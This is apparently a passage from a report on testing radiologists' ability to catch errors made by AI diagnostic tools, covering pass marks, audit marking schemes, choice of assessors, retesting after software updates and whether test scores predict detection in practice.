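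Any pass mark will misclassify some people. With a mark of 8 out of 12, a reader who catches half of such errors in the long run has a 19% chance of passing that part, while one who catches 80% has a 7% chance of failing. Doubling the test to 24 errors with a mark of 16 cuts these chances to 8% and 4%. A sensible compromise is to give a second set of cases to anyone who scores near the mark and combine the results.

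Clinicians who fail should get practice that addresses the reason they failed, then take another test with new cases. A test containing only 12 errors is too weak a basis for stopping a qualified radiologist from working, though a supervisor could reasonably check a trainee's AI-assisted reports until the retest.

If most of the department fails the test, the department could change its workflow. Berger and colleagues tested a system in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In each of the ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But on the cases where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, because people deciding on their own tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so it would be a poor remedy for a department worried mainly about AI errors.

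### Marking an audit

An audit submitted as proof of competence needs a marking scheme that rewards sound method, whatever the audit finds. In the scheme below, candidates earn two marks for doing an item fully, one for doing it partly and none for omitting it.

| Item | Two marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Names the finding, model version and minimum performance before seeing results | Chooses the minimum afterwards |
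| Eligible scans | Lists them from hospital records and counts those with no AI result | Relies on the AI's own log |
| Sample | Includes a random sample of unflagged scans | Reviews only the alerts |
| Reference standard | Uses readers who have not seen the AI output or the report | Uses reports written with AI and ignores the bias |
| Calculation | Scales the sample up to all unflagged scans | Calculates sensitivity from the reviewed scans alone |
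| Uncertainty | Gives intervals and shows the effect of doubtful cases | Gives bare percentages |
| Failure analysis | Checks whether a suspected cause is also common among correct outputs | Names a cause after seeing a few errors |
| Decision | Follows from the interval and the agreed minimum | Contradicts the figures |
| Understanding | Explains the method and adapts it when questioned | Cannot explain the work |

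A candidate might pass with 13 of the 18 marks, provided they don't score zero for the sample, reference standard or calculation. A candidate in a small hospital who can't find independent readers could earn one mark for using the original reports instead and explaining how this makes the tool look better than it is.

Given the earlier audit of 2,000 head CTs, one candidate might calculate sensitivity from the reviewed scans alone and recommend keeping the tool. Another might scale up the sample to account for the unreviewed scans and conclude that the audit can't yet show whether the tool meets the minimum. The second candidate deserves the higher mark, even though their answer is less definite.

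The last item calls for a ten-minute interview, because audits are usually teamwork and a colleague may have done the statistics. The assessor could ask how the results would have changed if the 300 unflagged scans had contained six bleeds instead of three. A candidate who understands the method will work out that the tool would probably have missed 36 bleeds, and that its sensitivity would have fallen from 89% to about 80%.

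### Who should assess

Supervisors may feel unable to judge a trainee's competence with AI, as *Radiology AI training and assessment* warns, so seniority alone is a poor qualification. A department can divide the work so that nobody needs every skill:

- Specialists in the relevant body area confirm the diagnoses.
- A radiologist who knows the tool chooses the errors and takes the test before marking anyone else's.
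- A statistician helps to mark audits.
- An assessor from another hospital sits in on borderline decisions, since colleagues may be reluctant to fail each other.

The manufacturer can supply technical information but should not choose the cases, because it has an interest in the tool looking reliable.

Free-text reports are harder to mark than a reading test with fixed answers. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, two assessors graded the same 78 lymphoma reports. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable for research, but one assessor could still pass a candidate whom the other would fail. Two people should mark each audit separately, after practising on a few old ones and discussing where they differ.

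The same study suggests that radiologists' own impressions are a poor measure of how AI errors affect their reports. Six of the nine readers felt that the AI's outlines had biased them, but in 80 of the 88 readings with a faulty outline, the fault did not make the report worse.

### Retesting after a software change

An update to the AI can make both the test and the reader's knowledge out of date. Before anyone takes the test again, the department should run all 60 cases through the new version, which may correct some of the 12 wrong outputs and introduce errors into some of the 48 right ones. Showing the old outputs would test readers on a version they no longer use.

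How much radiologists need retesting after an AI update depends on what has changed. If the new version gives the same output on nearly all the stored cases and raises alerts at the same rate, a notice to staff is enough. If it makes a new kind of error, radiologists should practise on examples of that error and take a short test that includes different examples. If the AI changes from marking findings to drafting reports, radiologists need a new test, because they have to check every sentence and look for omissions.

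Repeating the same cases is also a problem because readers remember them. A department with 60 cases could keep 40 and replace 20, mixing old and new cases as Zhang and colleagues did in their ultrasound examinations. If scores rise on the old cases but not on the new ones, the readers have probably remembered the old cases rather than become better at detecting errors. The new cases must include several errors, or scores on them will be a poor measure of error detection.

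The department also has to decide how often to retest clinicians when the software stays the same. Every two years might be practical, with an earlier test for anyone returning from long leave.

### Whether the test predicts detection at work

A high score shows that a reader can detect errors when they expect some. One output in five is wrong in the test, compared with about one in 17 at Hospital A, where a miss occurs in only one scan in 200. A radiologist who carefully searches every unmarked scan for three hours may stop doing so after months in which the tool has rarely missed anything. Test conditions can also prompt checking that wouldn't happen at work. For example, Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge each source before giving a final answer, whereas a doctor in a hurry might not open the sources at all.

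The experiments described so far measured how readers behaved during the study, but did not compare each reader's score with the AI errors they later caught or missed in practice. Morales-Cevallos and colleagues also found little evidence on how AI literacy affects long-term clinical performance. Until someone compares test scores with later practice, a pass is best treated as a minimum requirement. A radiologist who can't reject wrong output in a test is unlikely to do better on a busy shift, but one who passes may still accept wrong output at work.

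A group of hospitals could run the comparison by testing their radiologists, waiting a year, identifying the tool's misses from patients' later diagnoses, and checking whether the radiologist who read each scan had found the abnormality. At Hospital A's rates, a radiologist who reads 3,000 scans a year would encounter about 15 of these misses. If they caught ten, the confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from 42% to 85%, so a year of scans would measure one radiologist's detection rate hardly better than the test does. The hospitals would need many radiologists to see whether those with higher test scores caught more errors on average.

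A quicker method is to add old scans with known AI errors to the ordinary worklist, with the radiologists' agreement but without telling them when. This would measure detection when errors appear about as often as they do in normal practice. It would take up reading time and require a reliable safeguard to keep the reports on these scans out of patients' files. Nobody should plant a wrong output on a current patient's scan.
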